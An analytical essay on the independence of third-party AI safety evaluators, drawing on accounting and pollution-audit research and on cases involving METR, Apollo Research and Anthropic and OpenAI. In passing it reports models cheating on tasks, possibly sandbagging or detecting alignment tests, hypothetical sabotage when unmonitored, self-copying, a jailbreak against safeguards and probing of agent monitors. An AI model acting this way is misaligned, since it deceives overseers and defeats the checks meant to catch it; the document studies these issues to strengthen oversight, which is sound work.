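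Bolton and colleagues noted that the issuer can still collect several ratings and hide the bad ones, so they would also make agencies disclose every rating paid for in advance. Their model leaves out repeated business between an issuer and an agency, which they acknowledged could bring back the incentive to please the issuer. The Cuomo agreement also didn't forbid payments after the first one.

They also identified a new problem with advance payment, because an agency that has already been paid has less reason to work hard. If more accurate ratings cost more to produce, and nobody can write accuracy into the contract, an agency that has collected its whole fee would do the minimum. In the model, its ratings would then be no better than chance, and issuers, expecting this, wouldn't hire it. If accuracy instead depends on analytical tools that the agency builds before it sets its fees, the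 agency would invest in better tools to attract clients.

An AI evaluator with a prepaid contract for June could have both kinds of cost, because it might develop its automated tests before signing but would have to do the manual red-teaming afterwards. A flat advance fee gives it little financial reason to spend an extra week following up a strange result. It would still want to protect its reputation, but outsiders can't easily tell a thorough search that found nothing from a quick one.

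### Polluting factories in Gujarat

The best experimental evidence on auditors' incentives comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants there with high pollution potential have had to hire private auditors, who visit three times a year and report to the state's regulator. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a reformed system on 473 plants for two years. They randomly assigned about half to the new system and left the rest under the old rules.

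Under the old rules, auditors often made up their readings. They reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in boiler smoke, but when independent engineers measured the same plants, 59% did. Auditors put 73% of plants just below the limit, at between 75% and 100% of it, but the engineers found 19% there. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant was within the limit. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit. Most of them made textiles, and a proper audit of a textile plant would have cost roughly 40,000 rupees. At the price plants paid, some auditors probably didn't take all the measurements.

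Under the old system, the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports, and an audit firm couldn't work for the same plant for more than three years in a row. By DeAngelo's reasoning, the three-year limit should have reduced the pressure on auditors, because it limited how much any one client was worth. But the regulator's review of the reports was mostly a formality, so auditors were unlikely to get caught. Duflo and colleagues also note that a reputation for leniency would make an auditor more attractive to other plants. The prospect of other clients therefore gave auditors a reason to be lenient, whereas DeAngelo had expected other clients to discourage leniency.

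Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned auditors to the treated plants, paid them a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund and had engineers recheck a random 20% of their readings. In the second year, they also paid more to auditors whose readings were closer to the engineers'. False reports of compliance fell by about 80%. The treated plants then reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with the dirtiest plants accounting for most of the reduction.

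Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more pollution at the treated plants. It is therefore unlikely that the new system simply attracted more honest auditors. The higher fee doesn't fully explain the difference either. Duflo and colleagues estimated that an auditor who switched from inventing readings to taking them would spend about 26,000 rupees more per plant, while pay rose by an average of only 21,000.

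It's harder to tell from the experiment how payment alone affects auditors. The sample was too small for Duflo and colleagues to test each change separately, and they thought some of the changes would fail on their own. For instance, if payment were central but assignment weren't random, plants could still shop for a lenient auditor. The researchers also fixed the fee in advance, which is different from having the plant pay in advance. A developer that picks its own evaluator and prepays a flat fee has adopted only a small part of the combination of changes that worked in Gujarat.

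When the bonus for accuracy began, the pollution that auditors reported at treated plants rose by 0.257 standard deviations relative to existing trends. This suggests that auditors on a flat fee had still been underreporting pollution, even though they knew that engineers might check their work. But Duflo and colleagues didn't randomise the introduction of the bonus, so something else that changed that year could explain the rise. A client that pays everything in advance can't hold back part of the fee as a reward for accuracy.

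### Auditors who were tougher on important clients

Studies of large accounting firms suggest the opposite. In *Does Size Matter?*, Reynolds and Francis (2000) examined 2,439 American clients of the Big Six accounting firms that had lost money or had negative cash flow in 1996. An auditor who has substantial doubt that a company will survive the next year is supposed to say so in a "going concern" report. Clients hate these reports and often change auditors after getting one, so auditors who depend heavily on a client have a reason not to write one.

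Reynolds and Francis looked at individual offices, because an office can depend on a client that hardly matters to the whole firm. Measured by clients' sales, no client accounted for more than 0.2% of a Big Five firm's business, but the average client accounted for around 8% of its local office's. The clients that mattered most to their offices were more likely to receive going-concern reports than similar companies elsewhere, the opposite of what we would expect if dependence made auditors lenient. The auditors also seemed to give these clients less freedom to adjust their reported earnings.

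Reynolds and Francis think the auditors were protecting themselves. A large client pays higher fees, but a bad audit of one exposes the auditor to bigger lawsuits and does more damage to its reputation. They calculated that if General Motors lost 10% of its market value, a claim for the loss would exceed any Big Five firm's annual worldwide revenue. In DeAngelo's comparison, future business from these clients was worth more, but what the auditor would lose if a bad audit were exposed had risen even faster.

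This is good evidence that a large share of fees doesn't automatically produce lenient reports. It is weaker evidence about payment by the audited company, since every company in the sample paid its own auditor. Reynolds and Francis assumed that auditors were objective about their less important clients, so equal leniency towards all clients would not have shown up. They also had to estimate each client's share of fees from its sales. Francis sent the paper to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) while it was considering whether to ban auditors from selling consulting services to the companies they audit. Francis argued that there was no evidence of leniency towards clients on whose fees auditors depended.

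AI evaluators have much less to fear from lawsuits than accountants do, because no court has held that they owe a duty to the public. A nonprofit with 30 staff would also be a poor target for a claim worth billions. Concern for their reputations may restrain evaluators almost as strongly as it restrains accountants, but if the Big Five were honest mainly because investors could sue them, the result doesn't apply to AI evaluators.

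### Bias that the auditor doesn't notice

In DeAngelo's model, the auditor weighs the consequences and decides whether to mislead people. Many psychologists think that real auditors rarely do this. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) proposes a theory of "moral seduction", in which professionals are often unaware of how far conflicts of interest have compromised them. *The Challenge of Auditor Independence*, a submission to the SEC, argues that regulators who treat the problem as deliberate corruption will rely on moral appeals and punishments, which do little about a bias people don't know they have.

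There is some experimental support for this. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) found that affiliation with someone who had an interest in the outcome easily swayed people's judgements, even when they had clear incentives to be objective. Their private judgements were biased in the same way as their public statements, which suggests they believed what they said.

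*Contingent economic rents* reports another experiment on the kind of pressure DeAngelo described, this time with 73 audit partners from four of the Big Five firms. They considered a case with or without low balling, and with or without revenue from non-audit services. Future profits that depended on keeping the client strengthened the partners' wish for a long relationship, which led them to distort the evidence in the client's favour before they had reached a decision.

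An AI evaluator might do the same with an ambiguous result. Suppose a model behaves deceptively in five tests out of 100. An evaluator who hopes to be rehired next year might decide that the five tests were badly designed, without thinking about the contract. The threat of exposure wouldn't deter this evaluator, because they don't believe there is anything to expose. Irrevocable prepayment could still help, because it reduces the future profit that distorts the evaluator's reading of the evidence.

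In *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 1997), Max Bazerman and two colleagues called it "psychologically impossible" for auditors to stay objective while their clients hire, pay and fire them. That seems too strong. In *An experimental investigation of self-serving biases in an auditing trust game*, people playing auditors showed a self-serving bias, but it disappeared when they belonged to groups that put social pressure on them to conform to the group's goals. A professional culture might therefore protect auditors from their clients' influence. But that would depend on the group's goals, and a team expected to win more business from the client could have the opposite effect.

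Researchers also disagree about what to do while the evidence is incomplete. Nelson, a critic of Bazerman, Moore and colleagues, wanted to trust the profession and collect more data before reforming it. They replied in *Reports of solving the conflicts of interest in auditing are highly exaggerated* (2006) that doing nothing was riskier. For AI evaluators, whose contracts are new and mostly short, reform would at least be easier now than after developers and evaluators have built their businesses around those contracts.

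### Evaluators that take no fee

METR takes no fees from AI companies, and Transluce is charging OpenAI nothing for its six-week pilot, so the timing of payment makes no difference to them. But they could still lose access to the developers' models. An evaluator that studies unreleased models can't do its job if developers deny it access, and its donors may then give less. METR has admitted that its relationships with companies sometimes led it to hold back unflattering claims, which shows that the pressure can exist without a fee.

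Applying DeAngelo's comparison to METR means replacing future profit with the value of future access. The closest equivalent to irrevocable prepayment would be a fixed period of access that the developer couldn't cut short. METR's current access is more like the cancellable retainer, because there is no published limit on Anthropic's power to end it.

Access may also affect evaluators in ways that have little to do with fear of losing it. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman found that affiliation alone could bias people. Evaluators who spend months working beside a developer's staff will probably come to like some of them, and may start to see problems from the company's point of view. Neither prepayment nor donors' money would prevent this. But it isn't a good reason to keep evaluators out, because they will also understand the company much better than an outsider could.

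Accenture has a different problem, because it also sells services based on Claude. Suppose it makes a profit of $2 million a year from evaluation and $20 million a year from its other business with Anthropic. A nonrefundable prepayment for five years of evaluation would protect only one-eleventh of that annual profit, and Accenture could still lose the rest after a harsh report. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be required to disclose their financial relationships. Accenture's disclosures would need to cover its other business with Anthropic as well as the evaluation fee. Brundage and colleagues also urge the field to explore payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit.

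A biased AI evaluator is probably less likely to be exposed than a biased auditor was under Gujarat's reformed system. Engineers there could return to a plant, usually within a couple of weeks, and measure the same pollutants in the same place. Few outsiders can repeat a test on an internal model, and developers can redact the evidence from the published report. Brundage and colleagues warn that AI systems change so often that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. If a later test gives a different answer, the evaluator can plausibly say the model has changed.

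If the chance of exposure in the original example were 2% rather than 10%, the expected cost of a cover-up would fall from $2 million to $400,000. The evaluator with five years of irrevocable prepayment has $2.4 million at stake, so honesty would cost it a net $2 million. It would then be under more pressure than the evaluator with no prepayment was at a 10% chance of exposure, when honesty would have cost $1.8 million. On these numbers, better checking of an evaluator's work could matter as much as when the developer pays for it.

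## How can a developer's control over scope change what an audit finds?

A developer that controls the scope of an audit can get a clean report on a dangerously flawed model by keeping the evaluator away from the flaw, even if the evaluator is honest, competent and unpaid. This can happen by accident, because a developer will probably show an outsider the parts it understands best. Readers of the report can allow for a restriction they know about, so it matters a lot what the evaluator can disclose.

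### How much is a clean report worth?

Suppose 30% of models have a serious flaw, such as a tendency to sabotage work when they detect no monitoring, and a full audit finds 80% of such flaws with no false alarms. Of 1,000 models, 300 have the flaw. Auditors find it in 240 and miss it in 60. They also give clean reports to the 700 sound models, so 60 of the 760 clean reports are wrong. A clean report therefore lowers the chance of a flaw from 30% to about 8%.

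Now suppose the developer limits the audit to a random half of the places where a flaw could be. The auditors are as skilled as before, but half the flaws are outside their scope. They find 120 and miss 180. Of their 880 clean reports, 180 are wrong, so a clean report lowers the chance of a flaw only to about 20%.

If the developer knows where the flaw is and steers the scope away from it, the auditors find nothing. All 1,000 models get clean reports, and 300 of those reports are wrong. Readers learn nothing from a clean report, because the chance that the model has a flaw is still 30%, the same as before the audit.

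More generally, if *s* is the chance that the scope includes the flaw, the chance of a flaw after a clean report is 0.3 × (1 − 0.8*s*) ÷ (1 − 0.24*s*).

| Chance that the scope includes the flaw | Flaws found, out of 300 | Clean reports, out of 1,000 | Chance of a flaw after a clean report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 240 | 760 | 8% |
| 50% | 120 | 880 | 20% |
| 25% | 60 | 940 | 26% |
| 10% | 24 | 976 | 28% |
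| 0% | 0 | 1,000 | 30% |

Extra hours bought under a retainer can't make up for a scope that leaves out half the risks. Even if the auditors found every flaw in a randomly chosen half, they would still miss 150, and a system with a clean report would have an 18% chance of a flaw. That is more than twice the chance after an ordinary audit of all the risks.

Steering can also be useful. Developers know more about their models than outsiders do, so a developer that suspects a flaw and wants help can point the auditors to it. Auditing the right half is then as good as auditing the whole. But readers usually can't tell why a developer chose a particular scope. A reader who thinks the developer is equally likely to have picked half the places at random or to have steered away from the flaw should put the chance that the scope includes the flaw at 25%. After a clean report, the chance of a flaw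 is then 26%.

The auditors in this example never raise false alarms, so a report of a problem is reliable whatever the scope. Real auditors sometimes raise false alarms, and a narrow scope can cause them. An auditor might read an alarming transcript without seeing the instructions that explain it.

### Choosing the model, the question and the date

A developer's most basic choice is which model or training run to show the evaluator. If it shows only the finished product, readers may apply the result to models that no outsider has tested. Apollo Research points out that a misaligned model could set up an unauthorised copy of itself inside the company, or try to corrupt its successor, long before its release. Readers can check which model the evaluator tested if the report identifies it precisely. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends disclosing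 the model's settings, tools and safeguards as well. But readers can't tell that the developer left out a more worrying model if they don't know it exists.

A developer can make a capable model look weak by choosing the question an auditor answers. When Britain's AI Security Institute tested models' hacking skills, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the units of text a model processes) improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest budget. A developer could ask what its model can do with 10 million tokens, get an accurate answer, and leave readers with too low an estimate of what a determined hacker could do. OpenAI recommends that evaluators describe such results as a lower bound. If the evaluator published the budget, a reader who knew what a serious attacker could afford could spot the problem, but other readers probably couldn't.

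The institute also tested the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, using malicious requests that OpenAI supplied. It found a single method that got past the safeguards across those requests, which was clear evidence of a weakness. Finding nothing would have been much less informative, because the test covered only dangers OpenAI had already thought of.

Even when a law requires an audit, the developer can partly determine what the auditor checks. Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to hire a third party each year to audit their compliance with the law's requirements (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*). But each developer writes its own framework, and a developer that promises very little has less to comply with. Readers can see how much a developer promised by reading its framework alongside the audit.

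A developer that controls the date of an audit can prepare for it. If a retainer agreed in January reserves two weeks in June, the developer has five months' notice. It could postpone a risky experiment until the evaluators leave, or invite them before it connects a new model to its internal systems. The evaluators would then accurately describe an unusually safe period, which readers might assume was typical. Knowing the dates of the visit helps readers a little, but doesn't tell them what the developer changed the week before. Charnock and colleagues discuss unannounced assessments as one option, and recommend continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every quarter.

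### Records and people

Evaluators who can see only how a model behaves may miss the reason for its good behaviour. Apollo tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately do badly when led to expect that high scores might block its release or cause the company to remove some of its abilities. The model still answered correctly. But OpenAI had also let Apollo read the model's reasoning, and in 52% of these samples Apollo found moderate or stronger signs that the model suspected an alignment test. It found none in the comparison samples. If OpenAI had withheld the reasoning, Apollo could have reported only that the model answered correctly.

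Missing records can also leave an investigation inconclusive. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the attack on Hugging Face, they could not question the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data, according to Charnock and colleagues. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Auditors with limited access can still make useful discoveries. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks trying to get past some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its AI agents, and found several vulnerabilities that the company hadn't known about. If the employee had found none, Anthropic would still have learned nothing about the systems left out of the test.

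Readers can tell that records are missing if the evaluator reports which requests the developer refused, as Transluce has promised to do at OpenAI. Charnock and colleagues propose that developers grant every request unless they have a specific reason to refuse, and tell the evaluator that reason. Neither measure would help much with files the evaluator has never heard of, because it can't request them.

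Employees often know about files that the evaluator doesn't. If the developer decides which employees may talk, the evaluator may spend weeks on the wrong question without anyone pointing it out. For example, OpenAI's list of approved contacts for Apollo might deter an engineer who isn't on it from quietly reporting a problem. Developers have reason to be careful, because evaluators working in their offices are likely to come across secrets unrelated to the assessment. Even if readers learn that an approved list exists, they can't know who would have spoken without one.

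### Follow-up and publication

Follow-up work can change a result substantially. METR measures AI agents by their "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that they can complete at a given success rate. Its first estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that the model had cheated on some of its successful attempts, and lowered the estimate to about six hours. A contract that ended after the automatic scoring would have left METR with the 13-hour estimate. By refusing more time, a developer might also prevent an evaluator from confirming that a strange result is dangerous.

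The evaluator may also need to return to retest a problem after the developer says it has fixed it. Otherwise, readers have only the developer's word that the fix works. They can notice this if the evaluator lists the problems it did not retest. They are less able to notice that the evaluator ran out of time to look for related problems, unless the evaluator tells them.

A developer with a veto over publication can turn several audits into false evidence of safety. Suppose it hires ten evaluators to examine a model that has a serious flaw, and each has an independent 80% chance of finding it. On average, eight will find it. If the developer blocks those eight reports, the public sees only two clean ones. A reader who initially put the chance of a serious flaw at 30%, and who believed these were the only two audits, would lower that estimate to below 2%.

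Anthropic had the right to veto METR's October review of part of its risk report, or to redact any of the review. Jurkovic and colleagues disclosed that Anthropic did neither and that METR changed none of its conclusions, so readers can be fairly confident that Anthropic didn't distort the review. But if a developer vetoed a review, readers might never learn that it had existed.

Delays can also mislead people. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI wants time to fix the problems assessors find before the assessors publish them. A delay is sensible for a security hole that hackers could exploit. For other problems in a model already in use, it may only keep users from hearing about them sooner. Readers could judge whether a delay was reasonable if evaluators stated when they first reported each problem to the developer.

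### What accountants do about restrictions

Financial auditors have rules about clients who restrict their work, and these apply even before an auditor accepts the job. Many countries use the International Standards on Auditing (ISAs). ISA 210, which covers the terms of an audit, requires the client's management to agree to provide all relevant information, anything else the auditor requests for the audit, and unrestricted access to the people the auditor needs to question. If management proposes a limit so severe that the auditor expects to be unable to give an opinion, the auditor must not accept the job as an audit unless the law requires the auditor to.

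Under ISA 210, avoiding a bad opinion is also not a good reason to switch to a weaker examination partway through an audit. If an auditor can't get enough evidence about the money customers owe, and the company therefore asks for a less demanding review, the auditor should refuse.

If management imposes a restriction after the work has started, ISA 705 requires the auditor to ask management to lift it. If management refuses, the auditor must tell the people who oversee the company, usually its board, and try to get the evidence another way. For example, an auditor who can't write to a customer to confirm a debt might find bank records showing that the customer has since paid it. If those records are good enough, the auditor can give an ordinary opinion.

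If a financial auditor can't get all the evidence they need, the outcome depends on how much of the accounts the missing evidence could affect. Suppose a retailer won't let the auditor count the stock in one of its 20 warehouses. If that stock is large enough to matter to readers of the accounts, the auditor would probably give a qualified opinion, which means the accounts are fair except for possible errors in that warehouse's stock. If the retailer blocks all 20 warehouses, the possible errors may be "pervasive", meaning they could affect so much of the accounts that a qualified opinion would understate the problem. The auditor must then resign if this is practical and legal. Otherwise, the auditor issues a disclaimer, which states that they couldn't get enough evidence to form an opinion.

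The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) oversees the auditors of American listed companies. Its standard AS 3105 is stricter about restrictions that come from the client. If a client significantly limits the scope, the auditor should ordinarily issue a disclaimer of opinion. The auditor must also leave out any list of the checks they completed, because it might distract readers from the disclaimer. American regulators don't accept a listed company's annual accounts if the auditor has qualified the opinion because of a scope limitation, so these companies have a strong reason to cooperate. An AI developer that obstructs an evaluator risks bad publicity, but its voluntary agreements carry no comparable penalty.

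AI evaluators could use the same kinds of opinion, but they would have trouble deciding when to use them because they don't yet agree on what a complete audit includes. Accountants roughly know this for their own audits, so they can judge how much a restriction leaves out. Charnock and colleagues propose a minimum scope for AI evaluators that covers the monitoring of a developer's internal AI agents, the security controls on those agents, and the alignment of the developer's models. That would at least let an evaluator state which parts of a standard assessment it could not do.

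#### When the client chooses the tests

Accountants can still work for a client that wants to choose the tests, as long as they don't call the work an audit. In an *agreed-upon procedures* engagement, under the international standard ISRS 4400, the client and the accountant agree on a list of checks, and the client confirms that they suit its purpose. The accountant then does the checks and reports the results without giving an opinion or an overall conclusion. For example, an accountant might compare 25 invoices with bank records and report that 24 matched. The report also includes a warning that further checks might have found other problems.

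If a developer pays an evaluator in January and chooses the tests in June, the evaluator could still honestly report that the model refused 490 of 500 dangerous questions and that the developer picked the questions. Readers could then decide how much weight to give the result. The developer would mislead readers if it announced that its model had passed an independent audit, because they might think the chance of a flaw had fallen to 8% when it could still be 30%.

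### Apollo at OpenAI

A developer's restrictions could prevent an evaluator from reaching a conclusion, as Apollo's current dispute with OpenAI illustrates. According to EconoTimes, Apollo says OpenAI has limited it to one part of one model's training, which may leave it unable to determine whether the models can act against users or whether safeguards would catch them.

The first of the four claims Apollo Research is assessing is that training never encouraged subversion. Access to part of one model's training could be enough to disprove this claim, because one clear example would refute it. It would not be enough to prove the claim, since the problem might be elsewhere in training. Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI gives it a specific reason to worry about this. That work showed that models can increasingly favour their graders' preferences over users' instructions as reinforcement learning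 progresses, and an evaluator who saw only an early part of training could miss the change.

The other claims need different evidence. To find out whether a model attempted subversion while OpenAI's staff were using it, Apollo would need records of that use, which aren't in the training data. To learn whether OpenAI would detect such an attempt, Apollo would have to examine the monitoring systems. Suppose a flaw was equally likely to be in any of the four areas the claims cover, and Apollo could examine all of the training but nothing else. In the earlier example, a clean report would then lower the chance of a flaw from 30% to only 26%. If Apollo could examine only one part of the training, a clean report would lower the chance even less.

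OpenAI disputes Apollo's account of the initial access. Its head of research, Mark Chen, was also disappointed that Apollo had tried to influence the decision while talks were still going on, according to Faisal. Apollo may therefore get more access later. Nightingale wrote in a memo that OpenAI had so far offered less than it had announced.

An accountant in Apollo's position would ask the client to lift the restriction, go to the board if the client refused, and give no opinion on the claims they couldn't examine. Apollo can do something similar in its reports because it has the right to describe the limits on its work. A careful reader should notice the gaps, but someone who sees only the headline that OpenAI has hosted an independent assessment may not. Apollo Research warned in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), published before the pilot, that embedded evaluations "may not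 amount to much" if evaluators lack the access they need.

### METR at Anthropic

METR had much better access at Anthropic, but its readers couldn't see most of the important evidence. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on computing, staff numbers, benchmarks and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

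METR was very uncertain about this figure and wouldn't have been surprised if the true one was nearer 1.3 or 3. Its main benchmark analysis gave 1.9, but other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR had seen a lot of internal evidence that could have helped it choose between these numbers, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative.

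The redactions stopped readers from checking whether METR had interpreted the evidence correctly, though they didn't limit what METR could find, since its staff had already seen the evidence. Being able to check matters more than usual here because, according to METR, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure what to make of it.

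Anthropic told METR that it was removing confidential details that might help competitors speed up. That's a fairly strong reason in this case, because a report warning about the speed of AI research could make the problem worse by helping competitors go faster. Anthropic also argues more generally that it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, and gives evaluators deep access so that they can report reasoned conclusions instead. But its right to redact covered all non-public information, whether or not competitors could use it, and outsiders can't check that each redaction had a good reason. Charnock and colleagues would define the right narrowly and have the evaluator indicate which redactions are material to its conclusions.

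METR's table of missing evidence at least lets readers see roughly what kind of material Anthropic removed. METR said its descriptions covered every redaction important to its conclusions, although some were hard to describe without revealing the redacted material.

Financial auditors don't publish most of their evidence either, so an accountant wouldn't call this a scope limitation. But the PCAOB's inspectors can read an American auditor's working papers, and investors can sue over a bad audit. No equivalent body inspects AI evaluators yet. Cotra argues that the field can't develop safety standards if it has to rely on judgements that outsiders can't examine.

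The access was still valuable to the public. In August Anthropic had published a risk report stating that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic was less confident in the private version. Its central estimate there was just under two, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but it considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied 1.97. METR's staff agreed in their *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic could apparently have redacted the private figures too, since they came from a non-public document, but it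 let METR discuss them.

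## Does a scope-limited retainer make an auditor dependent?

A narrow scope does not by itself make an auditor dependent, because an honest auditor can examine a small part of a developer's work and tell readers what it left out. Its independence is in doubt when it has something to lose by objecting to the scope or drawing attention to it. A retainer that leaves the scope open makes objecting harder, because the auditor accepts the job before it knows what the job covers.

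The argument that such a retainer does make the auditor dependent goes roughly like this:

1. The developer chooses what the evaluator examines.
2. That choice can hide the most serious problems.
3. Outsiders read the report as a general verdict on the developer's safety.
4. The evaluator stands to lose future work if it objects.
5. So the evaluator is not independent.

All four premises are true of some agreements, but only the fear of losing work supports the conclusion that the auditor is dependent. An evaluator that is paid by a foundation and will never want anything from the developer is under no pressure to reach a favourable finding, even if the developer shows it only one of three models. Its report could still mislead people about the other two. If another evaluator can examine whatever it likes but badly wants a second contract, readers have a reason to doubt its judgement even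 though the developer has hidden nothing from it.

### Every audit has a scope

Someone has to decide what an audit covers, and that choice need not make the auditor less honest. A laboratory that tests drinking water doesn't become dependent on the customer who collected the sample. It can report truthfully how much lead the sample contained, but its result doesn't cover water from other taps.

In financial auditing, law and accounting standards determine what a company's accounts must include, and the auditor, not the client, decides which invoices to check. An AI developer may be able to make both decisions itself. Brundage and colleagues accept that a single audit can concentrate on one area, as long as the field as a whole covers a company's digital systems, computing hardware and governance. One evaluator could then specialise in biological weapons while another checked computer security.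 But this works only if somebody notices the areas that no evaluator covers. A developer could hire three evaluators, assign each an area it was confident about, and announce that three independent organisations had examined it.

It also matters who within the developer chooses the scope. According to *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025), a company's chief audit executive usually draws up an internal audit plan based on the company's main risks, and the board approves it. The company still sets the scope, but the managers being examined don't. Similarly, an external evaluator is more independent if the board chooses its June tests than if the team that wants to release the model in July chooses them. Directors also want the company to succeed, so board control weakens the objection without removing it.

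### Some secrets are worth keeping

A developer may have good reasons to restrict what an evaluator sees, such as the fears of misuse and lost trade secrets that Anthropic cites for its redactions. Evaluators' own security is also a reasonable concern after the theft of METR's account key in March.

But a good reason for withholding evidence doesn't replace the evidence. An evaluator that can't read the monitoring logs knows equally little about them whether the developer was protecting its customers' privacy or covering up a failure. A suspicious refusal should make readers more worried about the monitoring, while a well-justified one should leave them about as worried as they were.

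Secrecy is also usually a better reason for keeping information from the public than from the evaluator. In a pilot in early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought. For especially sensitive material, Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a few members of the audit team read it at the developer's offices under a strict non-disclosure agreement, or giving the auditors an AI-written summary. A developer that still refuses should be able to explain why neither option would work. Sometimes there will be a good explanation, for instance when the material is secret by law.

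### Is a narrow test better than none?

People do mistake narrow tests for general verdicts. METR found that some people took its early pilots for audits. Brundage and colleagues call it an "abstraction error" when someone examines one part of a system and treats that as enough to judge the whole. Cotra worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because AI companies don't make structured, standardised claims about safety that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute. Such words make the mistake worse, because a reader who hears that a company has passed an audit may assume it was judged against a standard.

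Defenders of limited evaluations can reply that a narrow, honest test is better than none. Whether they are right depends on what people would have done without the test. In the earlier example, 300 of 1,000 models were flawed. Auditors who examined a random half of the possible places for flaws missed 180 flaws and gave 880 clean reports.

Some customers would use any model unless an evaluator had found a flaw in it. The audits reduce the number of flawed models they use from 300 to 180, so the narrow test helps them. More cautious customers use a model only if they think the chance of a flaw is below 10%, and without the audits they would use none. If they mistake the half-audit for a full one, they will put the chance of a flaw at 8% and adopt all 880 models, including the 180 flawed ones, but they will still use none if they understand how narrow it was, because they will then put the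 chance at about 20%.

Developers can usually release a model without an outside audit, and many people will use it anyway, so a narrow test is probably better than none in most cases. The argument is weaker for a hospital or government department that waits for evidence before buying. It fails completely if the developer has steered the evaluator away from the flaw, because the audits then find none of the 300 flaws. They don't protect customers who would have used the model anyway, and they can still mislead those who waited for evidence.

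### When can an evaluator object?

An evaluator that objects to its scope risks losing future business, just as it would by writing a harsh report, but the timing of the objection matters. Financial auditors settle access before they accept a job, whereas an evaluator on an open retainer may not learn the scope until months after it accepts.

Suppose the developer has prepaid $600,000, refundable until the evaluator does the work, and the evaluator has spent $250,000 of it on hiring and training. The developer then asks for tests that the evaluator considers inadequate. If the evaluator quits, it must refund $600,000 but has only $350,000 left, so it will probably run the tests. A non-refundable fee would help, but the evaluator might still break the contract by refusing tests that the developer has a right to specify. This is the most plausible way for an open scope to cause dependence,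 and it has little to do with how narrow the tests turn out to be.

Some evaluators object anyway. Apollo Research complained publicly about its access at OpenAI within weeks of announcing the pilot. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that Anthropic's August risk report would have been more informative if it had described the research speed-up as roughly a factor of two, rather than less than two. These examples show that evaluators don't always keep quiet to protect their access, but not how often they do, because outsiders never hear about the objections evaluators withhold. METR's admission that it sometimes held back unflattering claims suggests that some objections are withheld.

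An evaluator can also accept narrow limits, judge freely within them and tell readers what it couldn't see. METR did something like this in its updated review of the discussion of automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. METR saw five passages that Anthropic removed from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. It tried to mark every place where non-public evidence informed its conclusions, so readers can tell which conclusions they have to take on trust.

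This is a good defence of the evaluator's independence, but it relies on the evaluator being willing to report awkward limits on its access. If OpenAI did not let an evaluator test its strongest internal model, for example, an evaluator that hoped for another contract could write "we concentrated on the released model" and put that in an appendix. The report would be true, but readers would not learn that OpenAI had refused access. A narrow scope and a dependent evaluator are therefore worse together than separately, because dependence discourages the evaluator from telling readers about the scope.

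### The accountants' five threats

The international code of ethics for accountants sorts the things that can compromise an auditor's judgement into five threats.

| Threat | What could distort the auditor's judgement | Example in AI evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | A financial or other interest | The evaluator needs the developer's next contract |
| Self-review | Having to assess its own earlier work | The evaluator tests safeguards that it helped design |
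| Advocacy | Promoting the client's position | The evaluator recommends the developer's model to customers, then assesses its safety |
| Familiarity | A long or close relationship with the client | The evaluator's team leader is an old friend of the developer's head of safety |
| Intimidation | Actual or perceived pressure | The developer threatens to withdraw access because of a draft report |

A limited scope is not on the list. Accountants deal with it mainly in their auditing standards, which determine what an auditor can conclude from the available evidence. The code of ethics covers whether the auditor should be drawing conclusions at all. An auditor who can't count the stock in one of a retailer's warehouses can still give a qualified opinion on the accounts, but an auditor who owns shares in the retailer shouldn't give any opinion, even with access to every warehouse.

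A limited scope can still be a sign of dependence. One of the 2012 code's examples of intimidation is a firm being pressured to cut its work inappropriately to reduce fees. Suppose two developers each end up showing an evaluator one model. The first stated this limit in the January contract. The second agreed to three models, then hinted in June that a shorter examination would improve the evaluator's chances of being retained next year. The evidence is the same in both cases, but readers of the second report would have reason to wonder what else the evaluator had given up.

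Another example in the code is an accountant who feels pressure to agree with a client's employee because the employee has more expertise. AI evaluators presumably face this pressure constantly, since the people who explain a system to them often built it. An evaluator could accept a bad explanation of a strange result without any financial reason to do so.

Leftover retainer hours can also create self-review threats. If an AI evaluator spent 600 such hours repairing a developer's monitoring system and then examined that system the following year, it would be reviewing its own work.

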